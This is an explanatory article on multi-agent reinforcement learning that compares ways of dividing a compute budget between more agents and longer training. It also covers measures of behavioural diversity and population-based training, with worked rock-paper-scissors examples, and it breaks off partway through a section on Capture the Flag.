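# How many distinct agents to train, and for how long, in multi-agent reinforcement learning

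## Dividing a training budget among agents

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share the same surroundings, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, poker and team video games, and to study how groups share a resource or come to agree on an opinion.

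Agents learn partly by playing against other agents, and training those other agents also takes computing time. With a fixed amount of computing, a researcher can train one agent against copies of itself for a very long time, or train dozens of agents for less time each. Only experiments can show which works better, and they are harder to compare than they look, partly because researchers do not always mean the same thing when they say they held computing fixed.

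### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, now usually a neural network. An agent is one trained policy, and a checkpoint is a frozen copy of it saved during training. The other player is an opponent in a competitive game and a partner in a cooperative one. The way to get either that takes the least compute is self-play, in which an agent plays against or alongside copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, also count games against an agent's past versions as self-play.

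An agent in self-play can keep training without becoming harder to beat, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response (the policy that scores highest against that opponent) is always to play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. An agent that keeps moving towards the best response to its latest copy can therefore cycle through the three moves indefinitely.

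The way to stop circling is to play each move a third of the time, at random. If both players do this, neither gains by changing policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that position. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Then

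exploitability = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

where the maximum runs over everything player 1 could do against π₂, and the minimum over everything player 2 could do against π₁. Halving the difference averages over the two seats, so any built-in advantage of moving first cancels out. A policy of always playing rock has exploitability 1, the worst possible. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each brings it down to 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The equal mixture scores 0.

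Training a population, meaning a set of agents trained together or used to train another, is another way to avoid cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, the first agent might always play rock. A second agent learns the best response, paper. The equilibrium between those two is to play paper every time, so a third agent learns scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, which no fourth agent can beat, although each of the three is easily beaten alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses this game to explain policy-space response oracles, a method that repeats the same loop in games too large to write down. The loop converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full game if every best response and every intermediate equilibrium is exact. The drawback, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, is that each pass through the loop requires solving an entire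 reinforcement learning problem.

In cooperative games, agents can fail because their conventions are incompatible, rather than because one exploits another. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-step example. Two agents simultaneously pick one of two objects, and the pair succeeds only if the objects differ. An agent that always takes the first object succeeds every time with a partner that always takes the second, but never with a partner that also takes the first. No policy can get a perfect score with both partners. Wang and colleagues call the shortfall cooperative regret, which is the score a best response would get with a given partner minus the score the agent gets. Agents that trained together share a convention, so their training scores don't show how poorly they might do with other partners.

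### What a population is for

How many agents to train depends heavily on what the researcher wants them for.

Sometimes the aim is to find one good agent. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many copies of a model with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and adjust those settings during training, all within a fixed computational budget. The agents don't need to interact. Compute used on the agents that lose out contributes only to the search, so *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) recommends a small population for a one-off job on a fixed budget, and a large one only when the budget is flexible and the user expects to reuse the schedule of settings the search finds.

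A population can also supply opponents or partners for an agent outside it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) does this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which trains a pool of partners from different random starts, adds checkpoints from partway through their training, and then trains one final agent with the whole pool. In the cooking game Overcooked, with a stand-in for a human as the test partner, the final agent delivered an average of 8.4 dishes after training with 4 partners, 10.6 with 32, and 10.8 with 128, so enlarging the pool beyond 32 added little.

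Researchers cannot trade agents for longer training when the size of the group is part of what they are studying. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) put up to 1,000 agents on a social network, where each guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question and earns reward both for being right and for agreeing with its neighbours. Agents that put 80% of the weight on agreement best matched data from the social network Bluesky. At that level, conformity hurt accuracy badly on large social media networks, but much less on a small network modelled on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. It is also unclear how many distinct agents "1,000 agents" represents, because all of them share the parameters of one neural network. The network receives each agent's identity number as an input, so the agents are distinct only to the extent that it makes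 them behave differently.

### The budget

Whatever the purpose, the main costs fit one formula:

R × (N × T + F + E)

R is the number of independent runs, each repeating the whole experiment from a new random start. N is the number of agents, and T is the number of environment steps each agent trains for, called its training depth. F is the number of steps used to train a final agent against the population, if the experiment includes such an agent, and E is the number of steps used for evaluation.

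For example, in Cramped Room, one of the Overcooked kitchens, Wang and colleagues generate 30 partners and spend 6 million steps training each one together with a best response. The final agent trains for 2 million steps after each new partner, so N × T is 180 million steps and F is 60 million. Evaluation takes 64 episodes of up to 400 steps with each of at most 13 test partners, or up to about a third of a million steps. Six runs bring the total to roughly 1.44 billion steps.

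The formula N × T omits the compute used for tuning. For every method and task, Wang and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of hyperparameters, twice each on a reduced budget. The formula is also accurate only if the compute per agent does not depend on the number of agents. In methods that compare each new partner with all the earlier ones, total compute grows with N², so training ten times as many agents takes a hundred times as much compute. Wang and colleagues trained no more than ten partners with one such method, CoMeDi, because larger populations exceeded the time available.

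The larger difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. Wang and colleagues fixed total environment steps for every method except Fictitious Co-Play. By their listed settings, on Cramped Room it received 23 training runs of 2 million steps each, plus 60 million steps for the final agent, less than half of what the other methods had. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) fixed the steps per agent and the elapsed time. Its Overcooked agents each trained for 3 billion steps over three days, on one graphics processor (GPU) per agent, whether the population had one member or eight. The population of eight therefore used eight times as many steps and GPU-hours as the single agent in the same elapsed time.

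Memory is another limit, and it can reverse the ranking. *Fast Population-Based Reinforcement Learning on a Single Machine* (Flajolet, Bizon Monroc et al., 2022) compares three ways to train a population: one agent after another, which is slow; one processor per agent, which is expensive; or all the agents together on one processor. The small networks common in this field leave most of a modern chip idle, so training all the agents together takes little more time than training one, until the chip runs out of memory or capacity for parallel work. The total number of steps still rises in proportion to the number of agents. The extra agents therefore add little to the bill for someone renting a GPU by the hour, but with a slow simulator, the added steps still take substantial time.

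Counting steps at least makes the arithmetic easy. Take 16 billion steps, one run and no final agent, and leave evaluation aside for a moment. The money buys one agent at 16 billion steps, 4 agents at 4 billion each, or 16 at 1 billion each. Now suppose the researcher wants a full payoff table, the average result of every agent against every other, and plays 1,000 games a pair at 1,000 steps a game. (A thousand games pin down a win rate to within about three percentage points.)

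| Agents | Training steps per agent | Pairs | Steps for the payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 billion | 6 | 6 million |
| 16 | 1 billion | 120 | 120 million |
| 256 | 62.5 million | 32,640 | 32.6 billion |

For 16 agents, filling in the table adds less than 1% to the number of training steps. For 256, it takes twice as many steps as all the training, and the two are equal at about 180 agents. Games with more players need larger tables. By the general formula in Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald's *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024), 16 agents in a symmetric four-player game can form 3,876 different line-ups, which at the same rate would take 3.9 billion steps. Wellman and colleagues also describe methods that avoid filling in the whole table by simulating only some of the line-ups or predicting the missing results from those already played. Checking whether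 a given line-up is an equilibrium requires only its own result and those of the line-ups in which a single player switches agents.

A single agent has no payoff table, but evaluating it can still take a lot of compute. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five mid-sized games. In larger games the exact calculation is infeasible because it has to go through every possible course of play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead train a new opponent to beat the agent and record how well it does. This adds a training run to the evaluation, and if the opponent is weak, the agent will seem less exploitable than it is.

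### What counts as robust

An agent is robust if it does well with players it never met in training. In a competitive game, that means low exploitability, or at least good results against opponents from outside its training. In a cooperative game, it means scoring well with unfamiliar but competent partners, which researchers often test by cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together. Training budget spent on N, T or F is meant to improve this kind of robustness.

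A finding is also called robust if it holds up when someone repeats the experiment. This makes R, the number of runs, important, because runs that differ only in their random start can produce very different results. Extra agents can't replace extra runs, because agents that trained together share a history. One run with sixteen agents is therefore a single observation about populations of sixteen. McKee and colleagues used five runs for most of their comparisons of population size and twenty for Overcooked. Flajolet and colleagues think researchers should routinely use many runs to avoid drawing flawed conclusions. But R multiplies everything inside the brackets, so dividing the same 16 billion steps among five runs leaves 3.2 billion per run for a lone agent, 800 million each for four agents, or 200 million each for sixteen. Training may then be too short to show an effect that appears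 only in long training.

Researchers disagree about how to use the remaining training budget. Some favour many opponents, because in games with cycles every policy can be beaten by another. AlphaStar, DeepMind's costly StarCraft II program, trained against opponents with specialised roles. Rudolph and colleagues find that well-tuned self-play with a single agent does at least as well as the elaborate alternatives they tested, which suggests training one agent for longer. Researchers who study cooperation often favour a few well-chosen partners, and some researchers would rather vary the environment than the agents. Engineers who train populations on one chip doubt that adding agents reduces the training each one gets as much as the others assume.

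## Measuring how different trained agents are

Training 16 agents may produce 16 different ways of playing or the same one 16 times, and both outcomes take the same amount of compute. Telling them apart requires a measure of how different the agents are, but the common measures give conflicting results even for a population of four.

Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors. One always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. A fourth agent from a separate training run joins them, and it also always plays rock. Most people would say that only three of the four are distinct. Most of the standard measures don't give 3 before or after the fourth agent joins, because they don't count distinct agents.

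### Actions in the same situation

The most direct way to compare two agents is to put both in the same situation and see what each does. If an agent always picks the same action in a given situation, it is enough to count disagreements. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, use the Hamming distance for this:

d(A, B) = 1 − (situations in which A and B choose the same action) / (all sampled situations)

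In a newer version of Overcooked, the average distance between 80 trained partners and each of four families of hand-written partners was typically above 0.5. This is less than it may seem, because two agents choosing at random among the game's six actions would disagree 83% of the time. Knowing the distances within each family would make the figure easier to interpret.

Many agents randomise, so a single action doesn't describe them. Expected action variation, which McKee and colleagues devised to compare populations of up to 16 agents, handles this by comparing probabilities. They let each population play some episodes, collect a pool of situations from them, and sample every agent's action repeatedly in each situation. The score is

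EAV = average, over pairs of agents (i, j) and situations s, of ½ Σₐ |πᵢ(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)|

where πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that agent i takes action a in situation s. The quantity being averaged is the total variation distance. It is 0 if two agents have the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. (McKee and colleagues' pseudocode leaves out the ½, but their stated range of 0 to 1 requires it.)

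Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation. The three original agents form three pairs, each at distance 1, so the mean is 1. Adding a second rock makes six pairs. The two rocks are at distance 0 from each other and the other five pairs are still at distance 1, so the mean falls to 5/6, or 0.83, even though all the original agents are still in the population.

The average distance over all pairs measures how different two randomly chosen agents are, not how many kinds of agent there are. For example, if distance is the fraction of situations in which two agents disagree, 100 agents could form two groups of 50, identical within each group and always disagreeing across groups. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 are at distance 1 and the rest are at 0, so the mean is 0.505. The mean is also 0.505 for 100 agents that each disagree with every other agent in 50.5% of situations.

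Randomness can also make identical agents look different. If two identical agents each choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the researcher samples one action from each per situation, the sampled actions differ half the time, for a score of 0.5. With 100 samples the expected score drops to about 0.06, and it reaches 0 only with unlimited samples. McKee and colleagues accept that randomness affects the measure, arguing that a random co-player does change what happens in a game. Still, someone who wants to count distinct agents needs enough samples to avoid mistaking chance variation for a difference between agents.

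Population entropy has this problem even with perfect sampling. It averages the agents' policies into one, π̄, and takes the entropy of the result:

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a|s) log₂ π̄(a|s)

The entropy of the agents' average policy is 1 bit both for two identical coin-tossers and for two agents that never randomise and always choose opposite actions. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual agents gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for the coin-tossers and 1 bit for the agents that choose opposite actions. The rock-paper-scissors agents don't randomise, so the two quantities are equal for them. Adding the second rock player lowers both from 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) to 1.5 bits, because half the population then plays the same move.

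Total variation and entropy both treat actions as labels, which works badly for steering angles or motor forces. An agent that steers at exactly 10 degrees is at distance 1 from an agent that steers at 11, and also at distance 1 from one that steers at 90. System Neural Diversity, which Ray (2026) sets out in *Graph-SND*, uses the Wasserstein distance W₂ instead. Roughly, this is how far probability has to move along the range of actions to turn one agent's distribution into the other's. For n agents,

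d(i, j) = average of W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) over observations o collected during play

SND = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j

If both agents' actions follow bell curves with the same spread, W₂ is the distance between the two centres, so shared noise cancels out. But the score has no upper limit and is in the units of the action, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) used the same distance to hold teams at a chosen level of diversity. The levels that worked ran from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in a task where agents spread out to different goals, but from 0.2 to 1.0 in football. Whether a score of 0.3 is high or low therefore depends on the task.

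All these measures can detect differences that don't matter. For example, if one agent crosses a grid by going right and then up, and another by going up and then right, they choose different first actions but reach the same square at the same time. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can count different actions with similar effects as diversity. The measures can also understate a difference that matters. Two agents might act the same in 999 situations out of 1,000 and differ only in whether they open the door that decides the game, so their average distance would be only 0.001.

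The choice of situations matters just as much. Suppose two agents always turn left at the first junction. Their networks' outputs for the right-hand corridor are arbitrary results of training, and a pool of situations that includes that corridor will show the agents as different. McKee and colleagues draw their pool from all the populations they compare, so it can include places that a given agent never reaches by itself. Jing and colleagues collect situations by pairing each partner with an agent that acts at random, which probably produces many kitchen situations that two competent agents would seldom encounter. But leaving out every unusual situation would also be a mistake, since an unfamiliar partner may well push an agent into one.

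Comparing trajectories, meaning whole sequences of situations and actions, gives weight only to what agents actually do when they play. The usual score is again a Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time between distributions over sequences:

JSD = H(average of the agents' trajectory distributions) − average of H(each agent's trajectory distribution)

Small differences between agents compound over time. If one agent always stands still and another stands still 95% of the time, the total variation distance between their actions at any step is 0.05. Over 100 steps, the second agent's sequence matches the first's only 0.6% of the time, so the distance between their trajectories is above 0.99. In long games, nearly every pair of agents ends up close to the maximum distance. Ray also mentions measures based on occupancy, or how often each agent visits each state. These ignore the order of events,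 so they partly avoid this problem, but they miss strategies that differ only in order.

### Results against other agents

If different actions can have the same effect, it makes sense to compare effects. For competitive games this usually means working from the payoff table. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the table for rock-paper-scissors, which the formulas below call M, is:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
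|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat each row as a point in space. They call the set of all weighted averages of the rows the gamescape. A weighted average gives the results of a player who picks one of the agents at random before each game, so the gamescape covers everything the population can achieve by mixing its members. For rock, paper and scissors, the gamescape is a triangle. An agent that behaves exactly like another, or like a mixture of others, adds no new corner, so adding a second rock does not change the triangle.

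The gamescape's shape also shows how much of a game depends on skill alone. If each result depends only on the difference between two agents' ratings, the gamescape is a line, however many agents there are. The number of dimensions (the rank of M) can differ from the number of agents. It is 2 for the three agents in rock-paper-scissors. For a single long cycle of n agents, Balduzzi and colleagues show that it is n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even.

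To get a single number, they define effective diversity:

effective diversity = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Mᵢⱼ, 0)

Here pᵢ is the share of agent i in the Nash equilibrium of the table. Losses and agents with no share in the equilibrium add nothing to the score. In rock-paper-scissors, each agent has a share of 1/3 and there are three winning match-ups, so the score is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3. When the second rock joins, the two rocks split rock's share equally, with 1/6 each. Each rock beats scissors and loses to paper, which makes four wins, each with a weight of 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Scissors beating paper adds 1/9, so the total is 4/18 + 1/9, which is still 1/3.

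So effective diversity correctly ignores the duplicate. With this scoring, 1/3 is the chance that the first player wins when both players draw from the equilibrium mixture, not a count of agents. In a five-move version of the game, where each move beats two others and loses to two, the score is 0.4. With 51 moves on the same pattern it is 0.49, and it can never go above one half. The second population has about ten times as many distinct agents as the first, which would be hard to guess from scores of 0.4 and 0.49.

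Effective diversity can also fall to zero when the population improves. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the other three by 0.4 on average. Once that strategy is added, the equilibrium consists of it alone, and effective diversity drops from 1/3 to 0. Balduzzi and colleagues intend this, because they don't want to count new ways of losing as diversity. Perez Nieves and colleagues object that weak agents may still be good at some niche task, or may help produce stronger agents later in training.

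Their alternative, expected cardinality, uses every agent's results. It comes from a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours subsets whose members differ. The starting point is the matrix L = MMᵀ. Each entry of L multiplies two agents' rows together, opponent by opponent, and adds up the products, so it is large if both agents do well and badly against the same opponents. The probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it. For one agent, that is simply Lᵢᵢ. For two agents it is LᵢᵢLⱼⱼ − Lᵢⱼ², which is 0 if their rows are identical. The diversity score is the average size of the subset:

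expected cardinality = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal. With so few agents, it is easier to list the subsets:

| Size of subset | Weight with rock, paper, scissors | Weight with a second rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| 2 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 25 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 36 |
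| Average size | (6 + 2 × 9) / 16 = 1.5 | (10 + 2 × 25) / 36 = 1.67 |

The pair of rocks gets weight 0, as intended, but the score still rises. Half of the increase comes from the duplicate's row, which gives rock a second chance of appearing in the subset. The other half comes from its column, which gives every agent a second result against rock. This makes the rows for paper and scissors longer as vectors and raises their weight from 2 to 3. More copies of rock raise the score further, to 1.91 with ten rocks, but it never reaches 2, because expected cardinality can't exceed the rank of the table, which is 2. Subsets of three have weight 0 even without the duplicate, because the three rows add up to zero and any two of them determine the third. A measure built on this geometry can therefore never reach three for rock-paper-scissors.

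The advantage shows in the game with the dominant fourth strategy, where expected cardinality rises from 1.5 to 2.15 when that strategy joins, while effective diversity goes to 0. Expected cardinality is also less sensitive than the rank to small differences between strategies. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of a strategy that plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and another that plays rock 98% and scissors 2%. Adding the second to the first raises the rank by one, even though the two are nearly identical, while expected cardinality rises by much less.

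Both scores depend on how the researcher records a win. One option Balduzzi and colleagues suggest is to enter the probability of winning minus one half. This halves every number in the table, so the same three agents have an effective diversity of 1/6 and an expected cardinality of 0.86. Close contests also lower the scores. If each move beat the next only 60% of the time, the original scoring would give 0.07 and 0.21. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking populations that share a game and a scoring rule.

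These measures depend even more on which agents are in the table. With only rock and paper, paper wins every decisive game, effective diversity is 0, and expected cardinality is 1. Adding scissors shows that rock is part of a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in any game, an agent that looks worse than another may be the only one able to beat an opponent nobody has trained yet. Testing each population against the same fixed panel of opponents can make comparisons fairer. With rock, paper and scissors as the panel, for instance, the second rock raises expected cardinality only to 1.58. A fixed panel still misses differences that don't affect results against any of its members.

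### Compatibility between partners

In cooperative games, agents can be equally good and still fail together, as the earlier example of two agents choosing between two objects showed. Researchers use that failure as a measure of difference. If J(i, j) is the average score when agent i plays with agent j, a simple version is

gap(i, j) = ½[J(i, i) + J(j, j)] − ½[J(i, j) + J(j, i)]

For example, two drivers might score 1 if they pass each other safely and 0 if they crash. An agent that always keeps left scores 1 with a copy of itself, as does an agent that always keeps right, but the two agents score 0 with each other. The gap between the two scores is therefore 1.

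Two methods that Jing and colleagues use to generate partners build this into training. LBRDiv trains each partner πᵢ together with its own best response BRᵢ, and requires that

J(πᵢ, BRᵢ) ≥ J(πⱼ, BRᵢ) + ε for every other partner j

In other words, each best response must do better with its own partner than with anyone else's, by a margin ε that Jing and colleagues set at 0.1. CoMeDi adds partners one at a time. It looks for the existing partner that the newcomer already plays best with, and trains the newcomer to maximise

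J_self-play − α J_cross-play + β J_mixed-play

Cross-play here means that the new agent plays with the existing agent it is most compatible with. In mixed play, it plays sometimes with that agent and sometimes with its own best response.

An agent that plays badly with everyone has low cross-play scores, so these need to be compared with its self-play scores. Jing and colleagues also discard any checkpoint whose average return in training was 20 or less, then pick 20 partners at random from those that remain of the original 50. Even with both precautions, an agent can easily fake a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores by playing well with its usual partner and ceasing to cooperate when it recognises an unfamiliar one. CoMeDi's mixed-play term makes this harder because the new agent has to score well without knowing which partner it will get.

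Compatibility also misses some real differences. Two cooks might take different routes around the kitchen and deliver soup in a different order, yet never get in each other's way. Their gap is close to zero, although a Hamming distance would be large. For someone who wants to know which conventions a population covers, that is the right result. (Whether training with incompatible partners produces a better cooperator is a separate question.)

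### Descriptions and counts

Some strategies exist as text before they exist as behaviour, because a person or a language model has written them down. It is then possible to compare meanings. A text-embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, u or v, and the distance is usually

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Comparing descriptions takes little compute because the agents don't have to play any games. It also needs no shared situations, so it can compare strategies for different tasks. But similar wording doesn't always mean similar behaviour. "Always play rock" and "never play rock" differ by one word and describe opposite behaviour, while "keep your fist closed on every turn" describes the same agent as "always play rock" in almost entirely different words. The measured distance between such sentences depends on the model used, so the second rock player might count as new only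 because someone phrased its description differently. Even an accurate description states what an agent is supposed to do, which may not be what it learned.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) compares policies by their behaviour, although its system also produces text that could be compared. One language model writes instructions for new goals, another turns each instruction into a reward program, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward. Bolouri et al. then score every policy under every reward in the population. The resulting table has the same form as a payoff table, with one row per policy, but is not one because these policies never play each other.

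To count the distinct policies in this table, Bolouri and colleagues rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, round every entry to one decimal place, and remove duplicate rows. A policy counts only if it beats a random policy on its own reward by more than half a standard deviation of the random policy's score. In the rock-paper-scissors table, both rocks end up with the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1), so one is removed and the count stays at 3 when the second rock is added. They also report the average cosine distance between rows, using the same formula as for text. Adding the second rock lowers this distance from 0.60 to 0.48, for the same reason that it lowers mean action distance.

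| Measure | Rock, paper, scissors | With a second rock | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 3 | 4 | Training runs paid for |
| Mean pairwise action distance | 1 | 0.83 | How often two random members differ |
| Effective diversity | 1/3 | 1/3 | How much equilibrium agents beat one another |
| Expected cardinality | 1.5 | 1.67 | Average size of a random subset that avoids similar agents |
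| Distinct rounded rows | 3 | 3 | Different sets of results, to one decimal place |

Counting rounded rows gives the answer most people would expect in this example, but with noisy results it can count exact copies as different agents. Results of 0.54 and 0.56 round to different values, even though they are closer together than 0.56 and 0.64, which round to the same one. The problem grows with the population, because each new agent adds a column in which two near-copies might round differently. If two near-copies had an independent 90% chance of matching in each column, they would match in all of 4 columns 66% of the time, but in all of 40 columns only 1.5% of the time. Larger populations would then appear to contain more distinct agents partly because their tables are wider. Testing every agent against a fixed panel helps here too, because it keeps the number of columns constant.

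### The cost of comparing every pair

Most of these measures compare every pair of agents, so the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of agents, as it does for the payoff table. Compatibility also requires playing new games for each comparison. With ten partners and ten best responses, Jing and colleagues' settings for LBRDiv (20 episodes of up to 400 steps for each combination) require up to 800,000 steps for one full table. Balduzzi and colleagues, who compared training methods on a fixed budget, did not count computing the table toward that budget because their populations were small.

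Action measures can reuse recorded observations, so they need no new games, but comparing every pair of agents still takes time. With 500 agents there are 124,750 pairs, and Ray timed one calculation of System Neural Diversity at that size at 15.5 seconds on a GPU. That is slow for a calculation that a training program might run at every update. Ray therefore compares only a sample of the pairs. Including each pair with a probability of 10% cut the time to 1.55 seconds. In a training run with 100 agents, the sampled score followed the full one at every logged point.

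The guarantee behind this is a standard one for sampling. If m is the number of sampled pairs and D the largest distance any pair can have, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|sampled SND − full SND| ≤ D × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 500 agents and a 10% sample, m is about 12,500, and the error is at most 1.2% of D with 95% confidence. For 100 agents, the bound is about 6%. For 16 agents, a 10% sample is only 12 pairs and the bound is 39% of D, which is too loose to be useful, but there are few enough pairs to compare all 120. A more even sample does better in practice. When Ray compared each of 500 agents with exactly nine others, chosen at random, the result came within 0.13% of the full score using 2,250 pairs.

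Choosing pairs for some other reason, such as comparing only agents that work near each other, changes what the score means. The score can then be zero even when some agents differ, as long as neighbouring agents are the same. Sampling makes the mean faster to estimate but doesn't fix its other weaknesses. A mean of 0.505, for example, could still come from two groups of identical agents or from a hundred agents that all differ.

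### Behaviours that move between agents

Every measure so far assumes that an agent is one fixed thing to compare. Büchi and colleagues study teams in which that assumption fails, because agents change behaviour when something happens, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out. They propose Neural Manifold Diversity, which drops the agents' identities and compares the behaviours in use:

NMD = average of W₂(π(o), π′(o)), with behaviours π and π′ drawn at random from those in use, and observations o from play

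In practice they estimate it from the pairwise distances between behaviours sampled from many parallel copies of the environment.

Büchi and colleagues give an example with two players and two behaviours. One player attacks in the first half while the other defends, and they swap at half-time. If a researcher averages each player's policy over the whole match, both come out as half attacker and half defender, and System Neural Diversity is 0. Neural Manifold Diversity gives the distance between attacking and defending, which is the difference the team displayed at every moment. The diversity disappears only because of the averaging, and Büchi and colleagues note that calculating System Neural Diversity separately at each moment gives the same value as their measure. Neural Manifold Diversity matters more when the number of agents changes partway through, or when several agents share one behaviour.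 It may also help in training. When they replaced it with System Neural Diversity and changed nothing else, the median completion rate on a navigation task fell from 96% to 85% over five runs.

Distinct agents are harder to count once behaviours are separated from agents, because one trained network may produce several behaviours, and many networks may all produce the same one. In the opinion simulation, where 1,000 agents share one network, a researcher could give the network the same observation with different identity numbers and compare the outputs. If the outputs were all the same, the 1,000 agents would count as one distinct agent.

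## Population-based training: many agents used to find one good one

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. A common way to find good settings is to train many agents with different ones and keep the best, but this uses most of the compute on agents the researcher discards. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, shifts compute to the promising agents during training.

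### The algorithm

Each agent starts with random network weights and randomly drawn settings. All the agents then repeat the same loop in parallel:

1. Train with the current settings for an interval, which was 1 to 10 million steps in the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments.
2. Compute a score, such as the average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If the agent ranks in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and settings with those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
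4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and go on training from the copied weights.

Population-based training outputs the best agent at the end. That agent's settings may have changed many times during training, and those changes matter. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with the search's final settings fixed from the start, the agents did worse than under the full method.

Suppose four agents start from different random weights, and in each round the worst agent copies the best.

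| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lineage | A | B | C | D | 4 |
| Score, round 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | |
| Lineage after copying | A | B | C | A | 3 |
| Score, round 2 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 16 | |
| Lineage after copying | A | B | A | A | 2 |

In round 1, agent 4 copies agent 1's weights and its learning rate of 0.001, and the algorithm then raises agent 4's rate to 0.0012. The learning rate affects only later updates, so the two agents behave identically at first. Their behavior diverges once training resumes. By round 2 agent 4 is ahead, and agent 3, now last, copies it. The population still has four agents, but three descend from agent 1, and two of those three behave identically until the next update.

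A lineage that has died out can't return, so the number of lineages can only fall. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, and in both, every final agent descended from a single initial one. This would happen even if the rankings were random. With four agents and one replaced per round, all would share an ancestor after nine rounds on average. With 32 agents and eight replaced per round, it would take roughly 80 rounds, and a billion-step run that copies every million steps has 1,000 rounds. Agents with a shared ancestor can still diverge in behavior if they train apart for long enough, but the size of the population is not evidence that they have.

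### What more agents add

Jaderberg and colleagues tested several population sizes on four Atari games, giving every agent the same number of steps. The scores below are for the best agent, averaged over three runs. The comparison column shows results for 80 agents trained independently with randomly drawn settings.

| Game | 80 independent agents | 10 with copying | 20 with copying | 40 with copying | 80 with copying |
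|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 2,055 | 1,511 | 2,454 | 2,752 | 3,018 |
| Gravitar | 4,279 | 4,110 | 4,202 | 4,481 | 5,386 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,506 | 5,509 | 5,714 | 8,124 | 9,001 |
| Enduro | 2,166 | 1,958 | 2,213 | 2,228 | 2,292 |

Forty agents with copying beat 80 without it in every game, using half the total steps. This is good evidence that copying makes better use of compute, at least in populations of that size. With only ten agents, copying did slightly worse than independent training on two of the four games. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that 20 to 40 agents are enough for consistent gains, with diminishing returns after that. But because the steps per agent were fixed, we can't tell from the table whether 80 agents are a better use of compute than 40 agents trained for twice as long.

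The strongest argument for the method is that it searches for settings while training the agent. With enough processors, it takes about as long as one training run, whereas tuning by trial and error takes one run after another. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared its version of the method, with eight agents, against a conventional search that trained 50 agents to completion. The conventional search used up to six times as much compute, yet its average score was lower on five of seven simulated robot tasks.

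### Capture the Flag

The method became well known in multi-agent research when Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). In each five-minute game, two teams of two tried to steal each other's flags on a randomly generated map. The agents received only the pixels on their own screens and the game's points.

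The 30 agents also served as one another's teammates and opponents. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then chose three others of similar skill:

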